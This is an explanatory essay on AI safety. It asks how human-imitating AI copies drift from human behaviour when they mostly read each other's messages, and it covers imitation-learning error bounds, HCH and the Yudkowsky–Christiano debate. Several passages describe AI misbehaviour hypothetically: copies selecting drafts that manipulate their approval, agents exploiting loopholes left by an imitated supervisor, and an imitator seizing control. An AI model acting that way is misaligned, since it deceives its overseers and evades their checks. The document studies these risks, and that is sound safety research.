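# Distribution shift when human imitators interact mainly with other imitators

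## Human imitators, and why they would end up talking to each other

A human imitator is an AI system trained to output what a human would output given the same input and history. Such systems interest AI safety researchers because a machine that behaves like a person should be about as safe as one. But the imitator learns to resemble people from records of situations that real people faced. If thousands of fast copies run together, most of what each copy reads will come from other copies. No person has ever worked in such a setting, so the records are a poor guide to what the copies will do.

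Suppose developers collect ten years of email and chat from an accounts clerk at a mid-sized firm, each message with the thread that came before it, and train a model to continue every thread as she did. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, call the person being imitated the demonstrator. They treat both demonstrator and imitator as policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability based on everything that has happened so far. Let h be the history (the thread, and whatever else was on her screen) and a the next message. Then π_d(a | h) is the probability that the clerk writes a after h, and π_i(a | h) is the probability that the imitator does. Training pushes π_i towards π_d, on average over the histories in her archive.

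The training distribution consists of those histories and how often each occurs. It contains many queries from suppliers but only one burst pipe in the archive room. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs the imitator receives in use.

Some shift has nothing to do with the imitator, as when the firm changes its tax software. But an imitator also causes shift, because what it sends affects what comes back. A curt reply to a supplier brings an angry answer, and the imitator then has to handle a kind of exchange that the more tactful clerk seldom faced. This is why Cohen and colleagues warn that deployment "could lose all resemblance" to training. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client after a blunder, and no simulation could anticipate what all the clients will want.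 When a single imitator works in an office full of people, the replies still come from the sort of people who wrote the archive, which helps keep its behavior steady. Imitators that deal mainly with copies lose most of that steadying influence.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very bad imitation on both counts, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. An imitation guarantee is an argument, either a mathematical bound or an informal case like this one, that an imitator stays close to a human and so inherits the human's safety. That safety depends on how close the imitator stays on the inputs it actually gets.

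### Why anyone would run many

An imitation of the clerk is roughly as able as the clerk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses imitation as a rival to its own approach of predicting humans under chosen conditions, finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would make a model more able than the people it imitates. Getting more work done than one clerk could do therefore requires running imitations faster, running many of them, and dividing the work among them.

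Michael Cohen made a proposal of this kind in 2019. A group of people in a house with a computer would see text, images and video, hear audio, and respond at the keyboard, taking turns and working together as they liked. Their keystrokes would count as actions, and whatever reached them between one action and the next would count as an observation. Developers would fit a model to the household's policy, freeze it once it was good enough, and run many copies at far more than human speed. In a variant, the people would stay on call for decisions where the model was unsure. The hope was that the copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI, largely by monitoring people and computers.

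Cohen did not know how many copies that would take. He was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough, which would allow one watcher for each person on Earth, and he thought it plausible that further discussion would persuade him that a thousand were enough. The copies' tasks would include writing code, learning to hack, managing other imitations and reporting to a boss. His plan therefore has some copies managing others. The households that supply the data contain no examples of this unless somebody deliberately stages them.

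Companies have since begun to gather similar data for commercial use. In April 2026, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* (iTnews, 2026) reported, based on memos seen by Reuters, that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to record clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, as training data for agents that do office work. The company's chief technology officer described a future in which agents do most of the work while employees direct and review them. By June, Meta was pausing the programme after it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). In August, Google won an auction for a bankrupt airline's internal records, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, for $10 million, though a judge had yet to approve the sale when *Google pays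 $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) was published. Such an archive has many examples of how airline staff write to each other, but none from an office with ten employees and ten thousand copies of one of them.

### What a copy reads

Suppose a firm has exactly that staff: 10 people and 10,000 copies of the accounts clerk. If everyone writes equally often, people write 10 of every 10,010 messages, or about 0.1%. Copies can write faster than people, however. With H people, C copies, and copies that each write r times as many messages as a person, the human share is

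H / (H + rC).

At r = 50 this gives 10 / 500,010, or about 0.002%. Even one copy per person at that pace would bring the human share down to about 2%.

Suppose each person sends 50 messages a day, each to one recipient picked at random. The ten people then send 500 messages a day to some 10,000 recipients, so a given copy hears from a person about once in 20 days. Speeding up the copies doesn't change that interval, but it raises the number of messages a copy receives from other copies in between, from roughly 1,000 at human pace to roughly 50,000 at fifty times that pace.

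Real firms do not pick message recipients at random. A copy that answers the customer hotline might read only human messages, while one that reconciles ledgers for other copies might read none. These differences are part of the arrangement, meaning who sends messages to whom, how many copies run, how fast and for how long they run, and what memory they have.

The imitator's input is text, so a message from a perfect copy of the clerk, in a thread she might have had, looks just like a message from the clerk. Input that is 99.9% machine-written therefore need not be 99.9% unfamiliar. The shift has to come from properties that show up somewhere in the history, and there are several candidates.

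- The authors of the inputs change. The clerk's archive holds suppliers who misread invoices, a manager who answers in four words, a colleague in sales who always wants an exception. Among copies that mixture thins out, and the small slips of the imitator take its place.
- The partners are far more like the copy itself. When the clerk overlooks something, an auditor with other habits may catch it. Another copy of the clerk tends to overlook the same thing. A population like this, whose members share their mistakes because they all derive from one person or one model, is a monoculture.
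- The pace is different. In the archive a hard question waits overnight and somebody has second thoughts. Between copies a thread can run to four hundred messages before lunch.
- Memory between calls may be missing. The clerk remembers last spring's quarrel with a supplier, while a fresh copy has only the text that somebody puts in front of it. Cohen ran into this with the variant of his plan that keeps people on call. A person who steps in to make a decision might have time to review only the last hundred or so steps, and he accepted that the system would then imitate somebody with amnesia who works from notes.
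- Evidence accumulates that the reader is a copy: timestamps no human could produce, or a manager who mentions the other nine thousand. Cohen expected that if real people would begin to suspect, after odd enough observations, that they were running on a computer, an accurate imitation would output whatever such people would output. Hardly anyone has recorded what that is.

### Copying error, coverage gap and human failure

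When a population of copies goes wrong, it matters a great deal why. Three different failures can look alike from outside.

A copying error is a small difference between the imitator's behavior and the human's on familiar inputs, and these differences add up. Suppose the clerk queries 95 of every 100 unclear invoices and her imitator queries 93. A reviewer who read a week of the imitator's mail would not notice the difference. But if 10,000 copies each handle 100 unclear invoices a day, they will leave 20,000 more unqueried each day than they would at the clerk's rate.

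The difference may not show in any single output. In a toy model by Cohen and colleagues, an employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for fussy clients, and a client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. If a client wants a Michelin star two nights in three and an imitator supplies one on one night in three, no single dinner is objectionable, because the client expects both starred and unstarred places. But each recommendation adds on average (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23, to the logarithm of that likelihood ratio, so the total passes ln 100, about 4.6, and the client leaves after around twenty dinners.

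A coverage gap occurs when the input is unlike anything in the human data, so training did not determine what the imitator does. For example, a copy of the clerk receives three hundred messages in one minute, all in her own style. The last one says that the approvals desk is also a copy of her and is waiting for her decision before it makes its own. No clerk ever answered such a message. Many models would fit the archive equally well but reply to this message differently, and nothing in the training favors one over another. The reply may be sensible, but the archive gives no reason to expect that.

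In a human failure, real people in the same arrangement would also behave badly or reason poorly. Suppose 10,000 clerks each have two minutes and a one-paragraph note from the previous clerk, and none of them can speak to anyone who has seen the goods. A fraudulent invoice could get past forty clerks because each assumes the others have checked it. An imitator that also approves the invoice is imitating the clerks correctly, and better training would only make the imitation more accurate.

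In principle, the cases can be separated by giving a real person the same history, many times if necessary, and comparing the results. If the person also goes wrong, the failure is human. If the person does better, the failure is a copying error if the history was of a familiar kind and a coverage gap if it was strange. In practice the test is awkward, since no person can read 50,000 messages in an afternoon and the difference between familiar and strange is a matter of degree. The failures also make one another more likely. For example, a few copying errors can lead a thread into a situation the clerk never encountered, and from then on the copies are working in a coverage gap.

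The distinction matters because the three problems need different remedies. More of the clerk's old mail helps reduce copying error. Closing a coverage gap requires records of people working in the new arrangement, or some way of keeping the copies out of it. None of these remedies helps with human failure, which requires changing the arrangement itself.

### HCH, the idealised case

Theorists often set imperfect copying aside and ask about a tree of perfect copies. The standard version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Paul Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies. In the office version, somebody asks the clerk whether the firm should change suppliers. She passes questions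 about price, reliability and contract terms to three copies of herself, and each of those may pass on three more. If this continues for ten levels below the top, the tree holds 88,573 clerks, and only one of their questions came from outside it. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though researchers disagree about whether the answer at the top would deserve the name. HCH is useful here because it removes copying error and coverage gap by definition, so whatever goes wrong in it is human failure. A version that somebody could build would replace each copy with a trained model's prediction of Hugh, which would bring back both copying error and coverage gap.

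### Today's language models are only partly human imitators

The systems that now exchange messages in large numbers are language models, which only partly fit the definition of a human imitator. Their training starts with something close to imitation, in which the model learns to predict text written mostly by people, though by many authors rather than one clerk or one household. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives scores for them, and is adjusted to score higher. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps near a purely predictive "base policy". The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the base policy, which limits the departure from imitation but does not prevent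 it.

Even real office correspondence is not always used to train imitators. In *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, Jacobs describes a market in which AI developers buy the emails and chat threads of defunct companies to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. An agent trained this way has learned from the clerk's surroundings, but it may be rewarded more for finishing the task than for finishing it as she would have.

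This makes it harder to infer how human imitators would behave from how commercial chat models behave. If two chat models flatter each other for a hundred turns, the cause might be a coverage gap in the text they learned from, or raters might have rewarded agreeable answers. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, since later training may have taught a restraint that imitation alone would not. A base model, which has had no such training, is more like the clerk's imitator, but companies seldom deploy one.

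## What imitation guarantees promise, and when they stop applying

Most mathematical guarantees about imitation concern one imitator that acts many times in a row. A guarantee for many copies working together needs much the same conditions, which are harder to meet in that setting.

### One imitator, many steps

Suppose the clerk's imitator handles a thread of T messages by itself. Let e be its error rate, the chance, averaged over the T steps, that it writes something other than what the clerk would have written if she had handled the thread up to that point. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 means the step was entirely wasted. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, for a given e, the imitator's total cost can exceed the clerk's by an amount that grows with the square of T.

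The argument is short. Until the imitator first departs from what the clerk would have written, its thread is one she could have produced herself, so e applies. The chance of a departure somewhere in T steps is at most eT. After a departure the thread may be unlike any of hers, and e tells us nothing about such threads. In the worst case the imitator wastes every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. So

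extra cost ≤ eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the imitator could waste up to 10 of its 100 steps. If each slip spoiled only its own step, it would waste 0.1 steps on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes actually accumulate at this rate. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of office messages in which each message carries forward from the previous one a note of whether an account is in credit or in debit. One slip flips the note, and every later note is wrong until another slip flips it back. At e = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong notes in 100 messages.

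Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to feedback, in which the imitator's past outputs become part of its later inputs. Their example is a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action almost always predicts the next one. An imitator that learns to rely on this pattern will brake once by mistake and then keep braking. Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal the problem, because the previous action in those recordings was always the human's. Similarly, the clerk's imitator might learn that one "payment on hold" message usually precedes another. If it then puts an invoice on hold by mistake, its own message makes it more likely to send another. This is called covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the human's response to any given input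 does not.

### Correcting the imitator on its own threads

If the imitator makes mistakes on threads that the clerk never wrote, developers can show her those threads. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that does this in rounds. Developers train an imitator on the clerk's archive and let it run. The clerk then reads the threads it produced and writes what she would have sent at each point. The developers add her answers to the data, train again on all of it, and repeat.

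The gain comes from measuring e on the imitator's own threads. Imagine that the imitator handles a thread up to some message and then hands it to the clerk, who finishes it. Moving the handover one message later changes the author of a single message. The cost therefore rises only if the two would have disagreed there, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong message can cost when the clerk takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover step by step from the start of the thread to the end takes T such changes, so

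extra cost ≤ uTe.

If a misfiled invoice takes three steps to put right, u is 3, and the earlier figures give an extra cost of at most 0.3 instead of 10. If the message sends money to a fraudster and nobody can get it back, u may be close to T, which brings the bound back to about eT². Corrections therefore help a great deal only when people can recover from the mistake. They also take a lot of human time (see the section on safeguards). DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

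Spencer and colleagues ask when developers can train an imitator without asking the clerk new questions. If the model can represent her policy exactly, enough old mail will do, because e approaches zero as the data grows. If it can't, the answer depends on C, the largest factor by which any kind of thread is more common for the imitator than in her archive. Plain imitation then does worse than the clerk by at most TCue, or T²e if that is smaller. With a good simulator of the surroundings, developers can remove the factor C by giving more weight to old examples that resemble what the imitator will meet. But if the imitator meets threads with no counterpart in the archive, C is infinite, and only a human who can answer new questions will help.

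Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle case, with an imperfect model and a finite C, is common in practice. They also found that popular imitation benchmarks fall in the easy case, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method will do well in the harder cases.

One advantage of an office of copies is that the partners are software, so developers can run the office in advance and see which threads arise. But reweighting can't help with threads that the archive lacks entirely, and such an office probably produces many of them.

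### A guarantee that need not weaken with length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone can avoid the growth with T², which researchers had considered unavoidable for more than a decade. The paper studied training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the imitator by ln(1/π_i(a | h)) for each message a that the human sent. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

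Take first a human whose every response is fixed by the history. Let n be the number of recorded threads, R the largest total reward that a thread can earn, and |Π| the number of candidate policies among which training chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator earns less than the human by at most

8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n.

T does not appear in the bound because the losses in a thread add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole thread, so training picks the policy under which the complete recorded threads are most likely. This controls the chance that imitator and human would differ anywhere in a thread. If they would differ somewhere in 1% of threads, the other 99% come out the same whoever writes them, so the imitator loses at most 1% of R, whether a thread has ten messages or ten thousand. The older argument starts from an error rate per step and has to multiply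 it by T to get the chance of a difference anywhere in the thread.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The human's policy is one of the candidates. The technical term is realizability.
- The total reward R stays the same as threads get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, though still not to T².
- One policy with shared parameters serves all the steps, as in a language model. With a separate rule for each step, ln |Π| grows with T, and the quadratic growth can return.
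- The recorded threads are complete and independent, and they come from the same environment in which the imitator will run.

The result is weaker for real people because their responses vary, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, even when a human can give corrections.

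Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not noticeably increase as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings.

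Later work has mainly shown how much these guarantees depend on their assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops realizability, the assumption that some available model matches the human exactly. That assumption fails for the clerk, because she acts on phone calls and lunchtime gossip that a model reading only her archive can't see. Suppose texts are T tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the squared distance between the best available model's distribution over whole texts and the human's is ε². The paper gives cases where training with the logarithmic loss picks a model whose squared distance is of the order of ε²T, up to a ceiling of order 1. If ε² is 0.0001, the model's texts could be thoroughly different from the human's after about 10,000 tokens, even though a close match was available.

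Any training objective that sums a loss over steps can provably suffer growth proportional to T. A statistical method can avoid this growth, but it is computationally impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better for one simple class of models.

The problem is worse for robots, because a steering angle can be slightly wrong in a way that a word can't. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives lower bounds on error that grow exponentially with the number of steps, and longer demonstrations do not help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies the case where developers first round continuous actions to a finite list. If the system being controlled is stable enough and the rounded policy is smooth, error grows at most with the square of the number of steps, and the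 paper's lower bounds generally match. An imitator that only writes text avoids most of this, but it cannot avoid misspecification. It is therefore safer to assume that error grows somewhat with length, and measurements such as the success rates of long call chains can show how much it grows in practice.

### An office full of copies

All of these results assume that the imitator is used in the same environment where its data was recorded. That assumption fails in an office of copies, where a message to the approvals desk gets a reply from a copy rather than from a person, as it did in the clerk's archive. The solution is to treat the whole office as a single system and compare it with the same office staffed by people.

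Fix the arrangement, and let the posts exchange N messages. With people in every post, the transcript could turn out in many ways, and P is the probability distribution over those transcripts. Q is the distribution when imitators fill the same posts. Let h_k be everything that the author of message k can see when writing it. Write p(m_k | h_k) for the probability that a person in that post writes m_k, and q(m_k | h_k) for the probability that the imitator does. The probability of a whole transcript is a product:

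P(m_1, …, m_N) = p(m_1 | h_1) × p(m_2 | h_2) × … × p(m_N | h_N),

and Q is the same product with q in place of p. An email from an outside supplier has the same probability in both offices given the same history, so it cancels in the comparison.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over transcripts drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to what people would do. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum,

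KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k E_P[ KL( p(· | h_k) ‖ q(· | h_k) ) ].

This is the chain rule for KL. The difference between the two offices is the sum, over all messages, of the average difference between a person and an imitator writing that message. E_P denotes an average over histories from the office staffed by people.

If the clerk queries 95 of every 100 unclear invoices and her imitator queries 94, the difference is about 0.0009 nats per invoice. An imitator that matches her perfectly, except for one message in a thousand that she would never write, also scores about 0.001 nats. The number alone therefore doesn't show whether an imitator is slightly laxer than the clerk or occasionally does something bizarre.

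### How fast the numbers run out

Pinsker's inequality uses KL to bound how much P and Q can differ in the probability they give to any one event, such as "a fraudulent invoice gets paid". The largest such difference, called the total variation distance, lies between 0 and 1 and is at most √(KL/2).

There is a sharper limit for events that people in those posts would never bring about. Sorting transcripts into those with the event and those without it cannot increase KL, and from this it follows that the imitators bring about such an event with probability at most 1 − exp(−KL). At 0.001 nats per message:

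| Messages | Total KL | Pinsker's limit on total variation | Limit for an event people would never cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 (no information) | 86% |
| 20,000 | 20 | no information | nearly 100% |

From 2,000 messages on, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 1 or more, which rules nothing out because no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. In the office described earlier, 10,000 copies each write 2,500 messages a day, or 25 million in all, so they reach 2,000 messages in about seven seconds. Keeping the limit at 0.1 for a whole day would require an average difference below a billionth of a nat per message.

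The bound limits how much could change, and most changes are harmless, so this does not mean the office will fail within seconds. Suppose the clerk signs 95 of every 100 emails "Regards" and her copies sign 94 that way. After enough messages, anyone who counted could tell the two offices apart almost with certainty. The total variation distance would be close to 1, with no damage done. Colleagues may also catch and repair real mistakes, as in the case where u is small. Once the bound stops applying, there is no longer a guarantee that the office works, and somebody has to check by other means.

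How quickly that happens depends on how the work is arranged. If the office splits its work into separate threads of 20 messages that never feed into each other, the limit of 0.1 holds for each thread, however many there are. More threads still make it more likely that at least one goes differently, but a difference in one thread can't spread to the others, as it could in an office where everybody's output becomes somebody else's input.

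### Which failure the sum describes

The growth of the total with N is copying error, and better training helps because it reduces each term.

Interaction among imitators adds nothing further to this sum. The formula already accounts for imitators reading each other's mistakes, because its averages are taken over histories from the office staffed by people. If developers had recordings of people working in exactly this arrangement, and trained on them until every term was small, the total would grow only in proportion to N.

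Nobody has such recordings. Training makes the difference small on average over the archive, but the formula requires it to be small on average over P, which describes 10,000 clerks who write mostly to each other at fifty times human speed. Suppose the difference is 0.001 nats on familiar histories, but 1% of the messages in P follow histories of a kind missing from the archive, and there it is 2 nats. The average per message is then about 0.021 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound after roughly 95 messages. A test on held-out mail would miss this coverage gap, because the average difference there would still be 0.001 nats.

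The result by Foster and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. Applying the result to the office as a whole means counting a complete office transcript as a single recording. Then n is the number of times that 10,000 people have been recorded working in this arrangement, which is currently zero.

The sum does not measure human failure. A small total means that Q resembles P, and P may be terrible. A perfect imitation of the forty clerks who let a fraudulent invoice through has a KL of zero. Cohen and Hutter's informal guarantee has the same limitation, because they argue from what humans have done so far in the posts they have held. Extending the argument to an office of fast copies would require some reason to think that people in the copies' posts would also behave well.

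### When somebody departs from the usual pattern

Even if Q equals P exactly, the guarantee covers only an office in which every participant behaves as in the recordings. Consider a clerk who files expense claims and a supervisor who approves them. For ten years the clerk has attached a receipt to every claim, because the supervisor would refuse any claim without one. The recordings therefore show the supervisor approving every claim. An imitator that approves all claims, with or without a receipt, matches the supervisor's recorded behavior perfectly.

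Replacing the supervisor costs nobody anything as long as the clerk keeps attaching receipts. But suppose she tries a $50 claim without a receipt, and it goes through. A hundred such claims would bring her $5,000 that she would not have received under the real supervisor.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) define two measures that distinguish these situations. In their setting, a coordinator privately recommends an action to each of several agents, as a navigation app does with drivers, and has learned to do so from an expert coordinator's records. The value gap is the most that any agent loses, compared with the expert's coordination, when everyone follows the recommendations. A coordinator's regret is the most that any agent could gain by deviating from its recommendations, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. In the expenses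 example, with the imitator as the learner, the value gap is zero and the regret gap is $5,000.

Tang and colleagues prove that closing the value gap need not close the regret gap. Their proof uses a game of H steps with two players who share all rewards. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both players. They follow the recommendation, and the game continues along a path that gives no reward. The learner matches the expert exactly along this path, so the value gap is zero.

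If the first player chooses action 2 instead, the pair reaches a state that no demonstration contains. The expert would have recommended action 3 to both players there, and the first player could not have gained by deviating further. The learner has no data on this state and recommends action 1 to both, so the first player can choose action 2 again and reach a path that gives a reward of 1 at nearly every step. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is H − 2, so the regret gap is 98 in a game of 100 steps. The deviation harms nobody in this game because both players gain from it, but the learner has created an incentive to deviate that the expert never gave. Even unlimited demonstrations would not have prevented this.

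This is a serious coverage gap, because the better the supervisor was at discouraging false claims, the less his archive shows of how he did it.

It is less clear how far this applies to human imitators, because the theorem assumes agents that look for their own advantage, and faithful imitators of an honest clerk would seldom do so. The regret gap therefore probably overstates the danger in an office staffed only by such imitators. But an imitator can still leave off a receipt through a copying error. If that happens once in a million messages, the office's 25 million daily messages would include 25 such errors. Suppliers and customers can also look for loopholes, as can agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward.

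Tang and colleagues offer remedies under two assumptions. If the expert reaches every state with a frequency of at least β, plain imitation keeps the regret gap at most on the order of euH/β. Here e is again the error rate, and u is the largest loss a single wrong step can cause when the expert continues from there. This limit may be weak, because β can shrink exponentially as the game gets longer. The MALICE algorithm removes the factor 1/β by reweighting the recorded examples, much as Spencer and colleagues do for a single imitator.

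The other algorithm, BLADES, extends DAgger and needs no such coverage. It tries every deviation that each agent might make and asks the expert what to recommend in the states that follow. With 10,000 posts and only ten possible deviations for each, the expert would have to annotate 100,000 sets of threads in every round. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to later work.

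## Would exact copies of people stay trustworthy among copies?

Suppose every copy of the accounts clerk writes exactly what she would write given the same history, however odd that history is. Anything that still goes wrong in the office is then a human failure. AI safety researchers have debated whether 10,000 exact copies of her would go wrong, mostly through informal exchanges and thought experiments.

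### What an exact copy rules out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticized Paul Christiano's plans at length in 2018. But he conceded that an exact imitation of a person is exactly as aligned as that person, meaning that it is just as well disposed towards everyone else. He would have been fairly comfortable giving Christiano enormous power, expecting to get it back, so he had little reason to object to the character of an exact copy of Christiano.

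He valued exact imitation because it avoids a problem with training by reward. Suppose developers reward a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits a mobile phone signal. An exact copy of an honest programmer would never add code that does this, because the programmer wouldn't.

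### Honest clerks in a dishonest machine

Yudkowsky objected that good parts need not make a good whole. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so good that people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not the same as understanding. Yudkowsky used it to argue that if the correspondence is about restaurants, the man's own taste in food doesn't affect what he orders, because he doesn't know which symbols stand for dishes.

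The same could happen to the clerk if each copy works for one day, receives slips of symbols, applies a rule to each and passes the result to another copy. Together, the copies might be running a program that plans a fraud. Every copy is honest and free to write a different symbol from the one the rule requires, but none of them knows which symbols matter, so their honesty doesn't prevent the fraud.

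This is a caricature of Christiano's plan, though he had described something similar, in which people live for a single day, pass messages around by phone number, and never see the whole picture. The short lives were meant to save data, because training a copy that works for a month requires many recordings of people working for a month. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, so he objected mainly to the short lives and narrow views.

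Yudkowsky also asked how the copies could invent Hessian-free optimization if they started the day knowing only arithmetic and were bright enough to grasp algebra by evening. This method trains neural networks using the curvature of the error, without writing out the full table of second derivatives. A newcomer can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparable picture that would let somebody without calculus use this method in a design. If the copies produced it anyway, he thought, they would be like a dog trained to operate a computer, and could not tell whether the result was serving good ends or bad ones.

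The copies can therefore understand the work only if a person could learn it in a day. If they don't understand it, their good character can't guide it. Real organizations partly avoid this problem. A finance director can't check every calculation, but she knows what the calculations are for and can question the people who made them. That works because those people have had years of training, whereas in a tree of one-day copies everyone below the director is as much a beginner as she is.

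### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that he was not relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes from optimization pressures, where some process searches for whatever scores best on a measure and finds something harmful. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. On this view, 10,000 clerks reconciling invoices would turn hostile only if something selected for that outcome, not merely because there are many of them.

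Yudkowsky pointed out that copies could introduce selection by choosing among each other's work. If a copy asks three others to draft a letter and sends the draft she likes best, the selection is harmless. But if she could somehow choose from a billion drafts, she would end up with whichever one was best at making her like it, which might have little to do with its merits. A strong enough search for the copies' approval would find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and that his plan works only if it becomes more capable without such optimization. They disagreed about whether hard intellectual work can be divided into small pieces without such a search. Christiano wanted to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run experiments on them.

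Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where long deliberation leads. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by searching ahead, training a network to predict what the search would find, and then searching again with the better network. Wins and losses provided a check on this process. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network trained without that check. Its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and trainers repeatedly teach a new network to jump straight to where the old one ends up. This process converges on whatever the original network would eventually have settled on, good or bad. Copies of a person who consult each other also have no final score to check their answers against. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting the person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had little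 time.

His point about optimization weakens the idea that a large bureaucracy of good people becomes malicious by default. It gives much less reason to rule out ordinary incompetence, because forty clerks can all miss a fraudulent invoice without anything having selected for that failure.

### Messages that reproduce themselves

Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, looked for a way a tree of perfect copies might go wrong without malice or external pressure. In his version of HCH, each simulated person has about two weeks of subjective time to answer one question, and can ask further simulations questions and get immediate answers. He asked what happens to text as it repeatedly passes through the same mind.

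He used the idea of an attractor, a small set of possible outputs such that a person who receives one of them produces another from the same set. His example was very sad text. If a person who reads something very sad writes something very sad in turn, then the next copy will do the same, and the messages further down the tree will all be very sad even though each one is different.

Text moves both down and up the tree, and Steiner treated the two directions separately. On the way down, a copy's first question depends only on the question it received, because no answers have come back yet. These first questions form a simple chain, which must eventually reach a copy that asks nothing if the tree is to work. Some chains wouldn't end by themselves. For example, a copy asked about malaria vaccines might ask another about malaria drugs, which might ask a third about vaccines. Even in a chain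 that does end, every question can be very sad.

Answers travelling up are harder to analyze, because each copy combines them with its own question and with other answers. Steiner therefore defined a probable attractor, a set that text stays in with high probability at each step. If that probability is 0.9, text that enters the set stays for ten steps on average and has about a 35% chance of staying longer. If the chance of escape falls quickly enough from step to step, the text may never leave. For example, with escape chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has a 50% chance of staying forever.

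Whether an error spreads among copies depends greatly on how they combine answers. In the tree described earlier, each clerk consults three copies, to a depth of ten levels. Suppose that 1% of the clerks at the bottom wrongly decide that a question about suppliers is really about fraud, and that the answers each clerk receives are independent. If a clerk adopts this idea whenever at least one of her three answers contains it, the share rises to 3% one level up, 9% two levels up and 91% five levels up. If she adopts it only when at least two answers contain it, the share falls to 0.03% after one level and practically vanishes after that.

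A monoculture weakens the second rule, because the three answers come from the same person. If the wording of the question makes one copy suspect fraud, it will probably make the others suspect it too. In the extreme case where all three always agree, taking the majority view leaves the share at 1%. This is why Steiner expected monoculture to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. He thought narrow messages might add to the strangeness. A person carries moods, half-formed doubts and memories from one day to the next, but a copy passes on only text, which the reader expects to be an answer.

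Steiner also thought that the attractors that matter would look fairly ordinary. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into passing it on would make a poor attractor, because one mistake in copying might ruin it. A lasting attractor has to repair itself, so that a message which strays a little from the pattern produces a reply closer to it. He suggested several candidates:

- A way of framing the problem, which each copy adopts because the question arrived in those terms.
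- An argument for working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem, which seems too important not to pass on.
- An emotional tone.
- A joke so funny, or a conspiracy theory so seductive, that a copy shares it despite having resolved to stick to the task.

Most of these are not bad in themselves, but they last because of quirks of human psychology, and good reasoning doesn't necessarily have the same advantage. Steiner also saw no reason to expect a single attractor of good reasoning that works for every question. The danger is greatest on questions where a person needs to change her mind, which is where HCH is supposed to be most useful. If she asks her copies for arguments that might overturn her outlook, she may get back whatever arguments spread best among people like her.

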